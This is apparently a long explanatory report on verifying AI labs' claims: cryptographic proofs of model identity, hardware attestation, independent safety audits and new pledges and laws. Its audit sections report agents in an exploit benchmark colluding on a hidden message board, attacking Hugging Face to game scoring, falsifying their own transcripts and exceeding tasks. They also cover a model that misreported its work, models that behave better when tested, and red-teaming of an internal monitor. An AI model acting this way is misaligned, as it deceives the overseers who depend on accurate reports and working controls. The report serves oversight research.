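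With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, which leaves a provider little room to cheat. The test, Token-DiFR, separated 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no extra overhead for the provider. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when it had to allow for different chips. One software package, even when run honestly, differed from the others about as much as a mild form of compression did, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline.

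A bigger limitation is that **only someone with the model's weights can run these checks**. For a closed model, the lab would have to give an auditor access to the weights and to customers' prompts, and the public would have to trust that auditor. Labs could also use the method to catch their own mistakes. One of the three bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 stopped it from choosing the most likely tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it went undetected for weeks.

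Checkers can save money by testing only a random sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with help from untrusted computers. The project used TOPLOC to check their work, rewarding valid results and penalizing invalid ones. Suppose a checker tests one response in 100 and a fake response saves the provider one cent. A penalty of more than a dollar makes cheating unprofitable, provided that the check catches every fake and the provider can't predict which responses will be tested.

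### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation uses a chip to confirm which software is running, so the checker does not need the model's weights. Some processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The provider publishes the hash of the program it promises to run, and the checker compares it with the signed one. If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them, the attestation can identify the model too.

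Attestation avoids the main computational burden of a cryptographic proof because the chip measures the program without proving each calculation. But the customer has to trust the hardware, including the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). According to noze, NVIDIA says that its H100 chips' protection does not cover "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This exclusion matters because the provider being checked usually has physical access to the machine.

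Google uses attestation in Private AI Compute, its system for running AI models on users' data in the cloud. noze reports that a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". This protects users if someone has tampered with a server. But if only Google can see the reference values, users still depend on Google to approve the right software. To check that software, an outsider would need a public list of approved programs and enough access to see what those programs do.

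Labs also want secure hardware for their own protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such hardware as a way to secure the company's model weights and its users' data. In the 2025 design, a security chip measures each stage of a server's startup, and another server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. Anthropic described the design as an early sketch.

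*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using the same hardware, trusted execution environments, to run safety benchmarks without the lab revealing its model or the auditor revealing sensitive test data. The lab and the auditor would agree on a testing program, and the chip would confirm that this program produced the score. Keeping the test questions private would also make it harder for a lab to train on them. The paper acknowledges that its method still depends on the hardware makers.

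### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. The provider commits to the weights, then writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. If one value is wrong, the provider's polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error if there are enough points to choose from. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) chooses from about 2¹²⁴ points, or 20 trillion trillion trillion. To keep the weights secret, the provider masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

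The checker needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. They do not have to trust the provider or a chip maker. Security depends on the mathematics and on the program that checks the proof.

Anthropic released a system of this kind, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

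Here is how FlashProve compares with Sable and zkLLM, a 2024 system. The tests used different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
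| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

Published accounts of zkLLM's speed disagree about what was timed. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues report 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to check it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same figures as the time to commit and the time to prove, respectively. The second reading is more plausible, since checking took only seconds for the smaller model in the table.

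Proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, that would take nine seconds.

FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline is the GPU time needed to read a prompt. Writing an answer takes several times as much GPU time per token, so the ratio should be lower for requests with long answers. A provider could also prove only a sample of requests. At the 72-fold ratio, proving one request in 100 would add 72 percent to total GPU time, and proving one in 1,000 would add about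 7 percent. Customers would have to choose the sample after receiving the answers, because otherwise the provider could use the right model only when it expected a check.

**The proof uses a modified version of the model.** A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If about 7 percent of tokens differ independently, a 100-token answer has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout (0.93¹⁰⁰). According to Ticong, none of 192 answers from the ordinary model matched the whole-number version at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers or accept a looser test. A failed match would not show that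 the provider had substituted another model.

Sable's version chose the same token as the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3 percent of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so whole-number versions often choose different tokens without being much less capable.

**The proofs also differ in what they cover.** By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer, though checking every token made no measurable difference to its speed. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling. According to Solberg, it would also accept an answer that the provider had cut short. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer ends. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's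 weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore unsuitable for closed models, but at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, it is practical for auditing open-weight ones.

FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The developers used Lean to prove that the method is secure, but the Lean proof does not automatically cover the faster checking program most people would use. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to Claude.

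### Proving ordinary answers, including the hidden reasoning

Song, an independent researcher, proposes a way to prove how answers were computed without changing how the provider runs its model. The provider saves its intermediate values as it answers, commits to them, and later proves that a random sample of the steps falls within normal rounding error. The proof would cover hidden prompts and reasoning without revealing them. It would also include the reported token counts, so it could support the bill.

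The number of samples needed depends on how much cheating the customer will tolerate. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a provider privately retried 2⁶⁴ times to get samples that missed the errors, it would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion.

At this default setting, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly and pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10 percent takes 6.6 times as many samples and raises the cost roughly in proportion. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would make most of the computation wrong. But Song also describes an unusual trick that could save about 70 percent of the work of processing a prompt and leave very little for the test to detect.

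In tests on five models, the rounding limits never rejected an honest calculation. However, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet shown that the fastest version hides everything it should. The design is promising for checking hidden reasoning but is still far from ready for a frontier model.

### Marking the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system that avoids most of this computation by putting a hidden mark in the reasoning summary. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30 percent of the tokens it can use, then trains a small add-on that makes the model favor those tokens when it writes summaries. The provider can use the add-on but can't inspect it or see the list.

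To check a summary, the auditor counts how many of its tokens are on the claimed model's list. Suppose the model's 200-token summaries contain 100 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with 65 would be five standard deviations below the average. The auditor needs no access to the provider's servers at this stage, but customers have to trust the auditor to keep the list secret and report honestly.

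Zhang and colleagues tested SUMMARK on four small open-weight models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest summaries. On average, it caught 99.9 percent of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5 percent in general questions and 100 percent in programming. Deleting words or reordering sentences barely affected detection. Translating summaries into another language and back reduced detection in mathematics to 79 percent on average. In the worst case, a different model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the real one 62.9 percent of the time.

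The larger weakness is that the test checks the summary, not the answer. A provider could answer with a cheap model and use the claimed model only to write the summary. Anthropic already uses one model to reason and another to summarize, so a mark in the summary could at most identify the summarizer unless something else tied the mark to the answer.

### Why the right model can still be unsafe

A valid proof confirms which program ran, but not that the model is honest with its users or that its written reasoning is faithful. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight and a ceramic mug before naming an official. A proof could have confirmed that Astra wrote every word, but it would not have shown how Astra arrived at the name.

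A proof also cannot reveal that a lab has sold a smaller model under a bigger one's name from the start. Customers would know that the model had not changed since the lab committed to it, but they would need other evidence of which model it was.

Independent evaluators could provide some of that evidence. If they published a model's commitment alongside their test results, customers could confirm that the same model was answering them. Anthropic suggests this as one use for FlashProve. The commitment should also cover the system prompt and any classifiers that redirect requests, because services running identical weights can still behave differently.

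## Auditing a company's safety claims

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, but many of a lab's safety claims are about other things. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed steps it had taken to secure the model inside the company, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, monitoring of all its actions and chain of thought, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Customers can't verify these claims by prompting Astra.

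Outsiders can test only the models a lab gives them access to, and some of the riskiest work may involve models the lab never intends to sell. A lab's decisions are even harder to examine. The public can see that a lab released a model, but not whether the model had failed a test or an employee had objected before the release.

A system card can describe all of these, but the lab decides what goes into it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

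Labs' public judgments of their own safety also differ. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models because of the cybersecurity risks of the upcoming Astra. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Readers can't tell from the two companies' statements whether Anthropic had better protections, less dangerous models, or a looser standard.

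### The case for audits

Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. In the 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for companies to publish more information, because many details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. But experience in other industries gives people good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

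These audits would cover the whole company rather than a single model. An evaluator who finds that a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack has learned nothing about an internal copy that runs without those refusals. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part as enough to judge the whole.

Some people who make this case would benefit from it. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and would have more work if labs adopted the proposal. The head of a firm that sells such assessments also wrote a *Fortune* article on auditor independence. These interests are a reason to look closely at how much a particular audit could have found, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

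Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | Duration | Access and evidence | What a favorable result means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Tests of one system, plus the company's own statements | The auditor found no glaring problems | Minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More internal information, including the company's safety arguments, and direct evidence for most conclusions | The claims held up in the areas the auditor sampled | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
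| AAL-3, high | Several years | In principle everything, including staff and internal messages about safety | The conclusion is very likely true | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several teams with full access, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Research now, and perhaps later to verify agreements between the US and China |

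An audit's assurance level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could provide very strong evidence that a lab is careless.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that existing assessments reached AAL-1 at best. At that level, an auditor might test a system through its API for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The system might still have that ability but show it only with skilled prompting. AAL-2, the level that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the leading labs, can catch sloppy work and selective reporting. But it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so it would not reliably expose a company that is.

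They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if substantial investment began soon.

### How an audit works and where it can fail

Suppose an auditor wants to check OpenAI's statement that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The auditor and the company first have to define the claim by deciding whether a training run counts as a deployment, whether monitoring requires reviewing the record of an agent's actions or only keeping one, and on what date the claim has to be true. The company may prefer a narrow version it knows it will pass, such as one that covers only its programmers' agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set the criteria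 themselves.

Next, the two sides **agree on access and publication rights**. The agreement should state which records, systems and employees the auditor can reach and for how long, and who can remove material from the report. If the auditor leaves publication rights until later, the company can bargain over them already knowing what the auditor found. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. If an auditor can't explain those limits, readers could mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one.

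The auditor then **gathers evidence**, and a biased sample can ruin the audit. If 2 percent of OpenAI's internal runs were unmonitored, a random sample of 150 runs would include at least one unmonitored run about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). But if OpenAI drew the sample from the monitoring system's own records, it would contain no unmonitored runs, however large it was. The auditor therefore needs a separate list of runs, such as one based on records of the company's computing use.

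The auditor tests the claim by looking for cases that would refute it. To test a claim about monitoring, for example, the auditor could run a harmless agent in different parts of the company's systems and check whether the monitor records it. A company that can watch these tests may prepare for them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe. Auditors also have limited time. If they spend two of their three weeks learning how the systems work, finding no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

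When the auditor **reports the results**, the company needs a chance to correct factual errors, but it may also press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the company's board the full report and the public a summary or redacted version. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. Financial auditing offers a precedent, since it has established standards for cases in which an auditor can't get the evidence.

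Finally, someone has to **follow up**, because a company may say it has fixed a problem when it has fixed only the example in the report. Even a correct finding can soon be out of date, because labs constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the behavior of public models continuously.

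### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can break into software through a particular flaw. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on its tasks, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of which were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

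OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the models did and why, and whether the models had tried to conceal it.

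The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July. The company first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and raw chains of thought, and later about 200 more. Late on the last day, they received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which turned out to contain more than 70,000 messages and files.

They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run new tests on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. During the investigation, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

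OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits changed the results. On the second visit, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, which OpenAI checked and estimated at roughly 30 percent. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

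This time, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for nearly all the rest. They didn't learn until this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

The investigators concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them, so that they could get credit for impossible tasks, rather than to steal answers. Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were small experiments,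 but the investigators could not rule out more subtle cases.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators did not catch it lying about what it read, but were not confident they would have noticed.

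This analysis used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit, which suggests their estimate is too low for incidents on this scale.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the short time on site and the reliance on AI agents. Both criticisms are fair, and the investigators had acknowledged that the reliance on AI was a serious limitation. But that limitation weakens their conclusions about the agents' motives much more than their findings on basic facts like the number of messages.

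The agreed scope left larger gaps. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also did not assess how training had produced the behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

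METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted a full investigation to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehavior and whether the company's countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the raw chains of thought. But Wijk and colleagues could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers who trust them therefore know roughly how much is missing.

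### The test of OpenAI's internal monitoring

While that investigation was under way, two other researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehavior. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which lasted from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, including the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

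The researchers mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored, and to find out whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. These questions bear directly on OpenAI's claim to monitor all internal deployments that use tools. The researchers found gaps in the system.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

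OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and told the researchers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting systems in use. The researchers had not verified the fixes. They had also tested the system only as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Their work therefore can't show whether OpenAI's later claim to monitor everything Astra does is true, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

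These researchers had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than the Hugging Face investigators did, but they could tell the public less. Some of this secrecy was justified, because a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker or an AI agent that came across it. But that risk does not justify stopping the researchers from saying whether OpenAI had removed something important.

Other labs have allowed similar tests. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

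### When a lab's own tests stop a release

A lab's own tests can also lead it to withhold a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

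The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. This makes the decision more convincing evidence of a working safety check, because OpenAI gave up a product with commercial appeal just before its annual developer conference.

After the Hugging Face incident, safety concerns led OpenAI to pause some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28, after tightening its safety and security requirements.

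The internal monitor has also caught at least one problem. On September 20, an agent in training that OpenAI had intended to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and some other work with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

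Self-assessment is more than publicity. A lab's own staff know its systems best, and unlike an outside auditor who visits twice a year, they can test a model long before release and stop a training run within hours.

The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results only because OpenAI acted on them and talked about them. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders could not have known that it had fallen short of an internal standard. Customers might eventually have noticed that the model misreported its work, but they would have had no reason to think OpenAI already knew.

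One shelved model also can't show how often the check works. Suppose five models fall short of a lab's standard, and the lab shelves one and releases four. If the lab announces only the one it shelved, it will look just like a lab that shelves every model that falls short. An auditor could tell the two labs apart by comparing every release decision with the test results and with the standard as written before the tests.

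Outside tests can also measure behavior that a lab's own tests do not emphasize. OpenAI found less serious misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol when it simulated internal programming work. Mint reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better in ordinary programming and worse when it has an incentive to attack something. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had too favorable a view of Astra.

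### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI chose whom to invite for both of the summer's reviews. On November 16, it announced longer assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (another AI research company) would work inside OpenAI to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI linked the program to its pledges under a White House accord.

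The assignments vary widely. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help find problems in models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a research service than an audit, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

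OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but argues that the terms do not fulfill that pledge.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

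Confidential access to employees matters more for checking some claims than others. Auditors can use logs to check whether a monitor covered a particular run, even if the company limits which employees they can meet. To find out whether managers overruled a safety team, auditors may need to hear from someone who was there, and that person might stay silent if the company will learn of the conversation.

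Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can often approve or reject individual members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine is not a neutral critic either, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its description of the limits on Apollo comes from Apollo's own announcement.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also lets them use some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Assessors can learn far more this way than anyone can through the API, even if they get less access than Altman promised.

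An auditor whose income depends on the company also has a reason to be lenient. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from the API credits. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need to rely on audit fees.

Even an auditor that takes no money from a lab is not fully independent, because it depends on the lab for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They worried that their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candor helps readers judge the report.

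Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Finally, they want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from companies.

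### Too few auditors, and what they learn

Few organizations can audit these safety claims, so the same ones do it repeatedly. METR's website lists eight reviews of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, monitoring or risk reports between March and early November 2026, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. If METR had a blind spot, it could affect what the public knows about several labs at once.

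The shortage also makes it hard to find an auditor with no history at the company. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on testing its methods for preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim. That experience will help Apollo's team know where to look, but it may make them less likely to question methods they helped develop. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Both could bring more people into the field, but neither would quickly produce someone who can examine a frontier lab's training systems.

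The Straits Times reports that labs also worry an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. The shortage of evaluators adds to this worry, because one organization may see confidential material from several competitors. Hackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

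Companies in other industries handle similar risks when they consider a merger. They may put confidential files in a closed environment and restrict access to a few people who take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. OpenAI's rule that its devices stay in the building serves the same purpose. Such measures are better than withholding the files because they protect secrets without limiting what the auditor can examine.

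### Models that behave differently when tested

An auditor with full access could still get a wrong result if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo trained models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. For o3, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognizing tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

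Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it treats as real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 30 percent of tests, an auditor will measure misbehavior in 7 percent of its tests. If further training raises recognition to 95 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, although the model behaves just as badly in real use as before.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem by studying what models do in ordinary work inside the company, one of the four areas Apollo plans to examine. The Hugging Face transcripts show why this is useful. Nobody had designed ExploitGym to test whether agents would work together to attack another company, so the agents had no such test to recognize. But they knew they were in an evaluation, and they practiced falsifying their transcripts to fool an automated check that OpenAI had not set up.

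The drawback of records of ordinary work is that serious misbehavior may be very rare in them. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, an auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The auditor would need software to search the rest, and would then have to test how much the software misses.

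## Laws, pledges and disclosures that could narrow the trust gap

So far, auditors have mostly been able to examine only what labs choose to show them. Governments can change this by penalizing false claims or making true claims easier to check.

Fines and better checks work together. A false claim pays if it earns the company more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false safety claim brings in $2 million, the fine is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. The expected fine is $1 million, so the company profits by lying. Tripling either the fine or the chance of getting caught raises the expected fine to $3 million, which is more than the lie earns. Better checks also catch sincere mistakes, which a fine can't deter, and let an honest lab distinguish itself from a dishonest one.

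### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
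2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish their audit results. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

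In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the signatories' case, calling the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. A pledge can also take effect much sooner than a law. Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly audits, but the audits don't start until 2028.

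Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* replied that the companies had promised very little. Law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies can define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, noted that the accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined.

The most precise criticism of the accord is in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, by someone who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The article notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nothing a company did could show that the statement was false. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the accord ends by saying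 that the companies "are committed to doing this", but without a deadline it is almost as hard to show that a company has broken that commitment.

On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

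These dates make part of the accord verifiable. In January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have broken its pledge. The dates do much less to ensure that the audits are good. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same pledge with audits of very different quality. The companies also had only four weeks to choose from a small number of qualified auditors.

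More federal policy may follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal task force, created on October 4, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1.

### Three sets of binding rules

California and New York have passed laws about the most serious risks from frontier models. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI, and the EU's code of practice gives companies a way to show they comply.

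| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What large developers must publish | Safety framework and risk summaries for new models | Safety framework and risk summaries for new models | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
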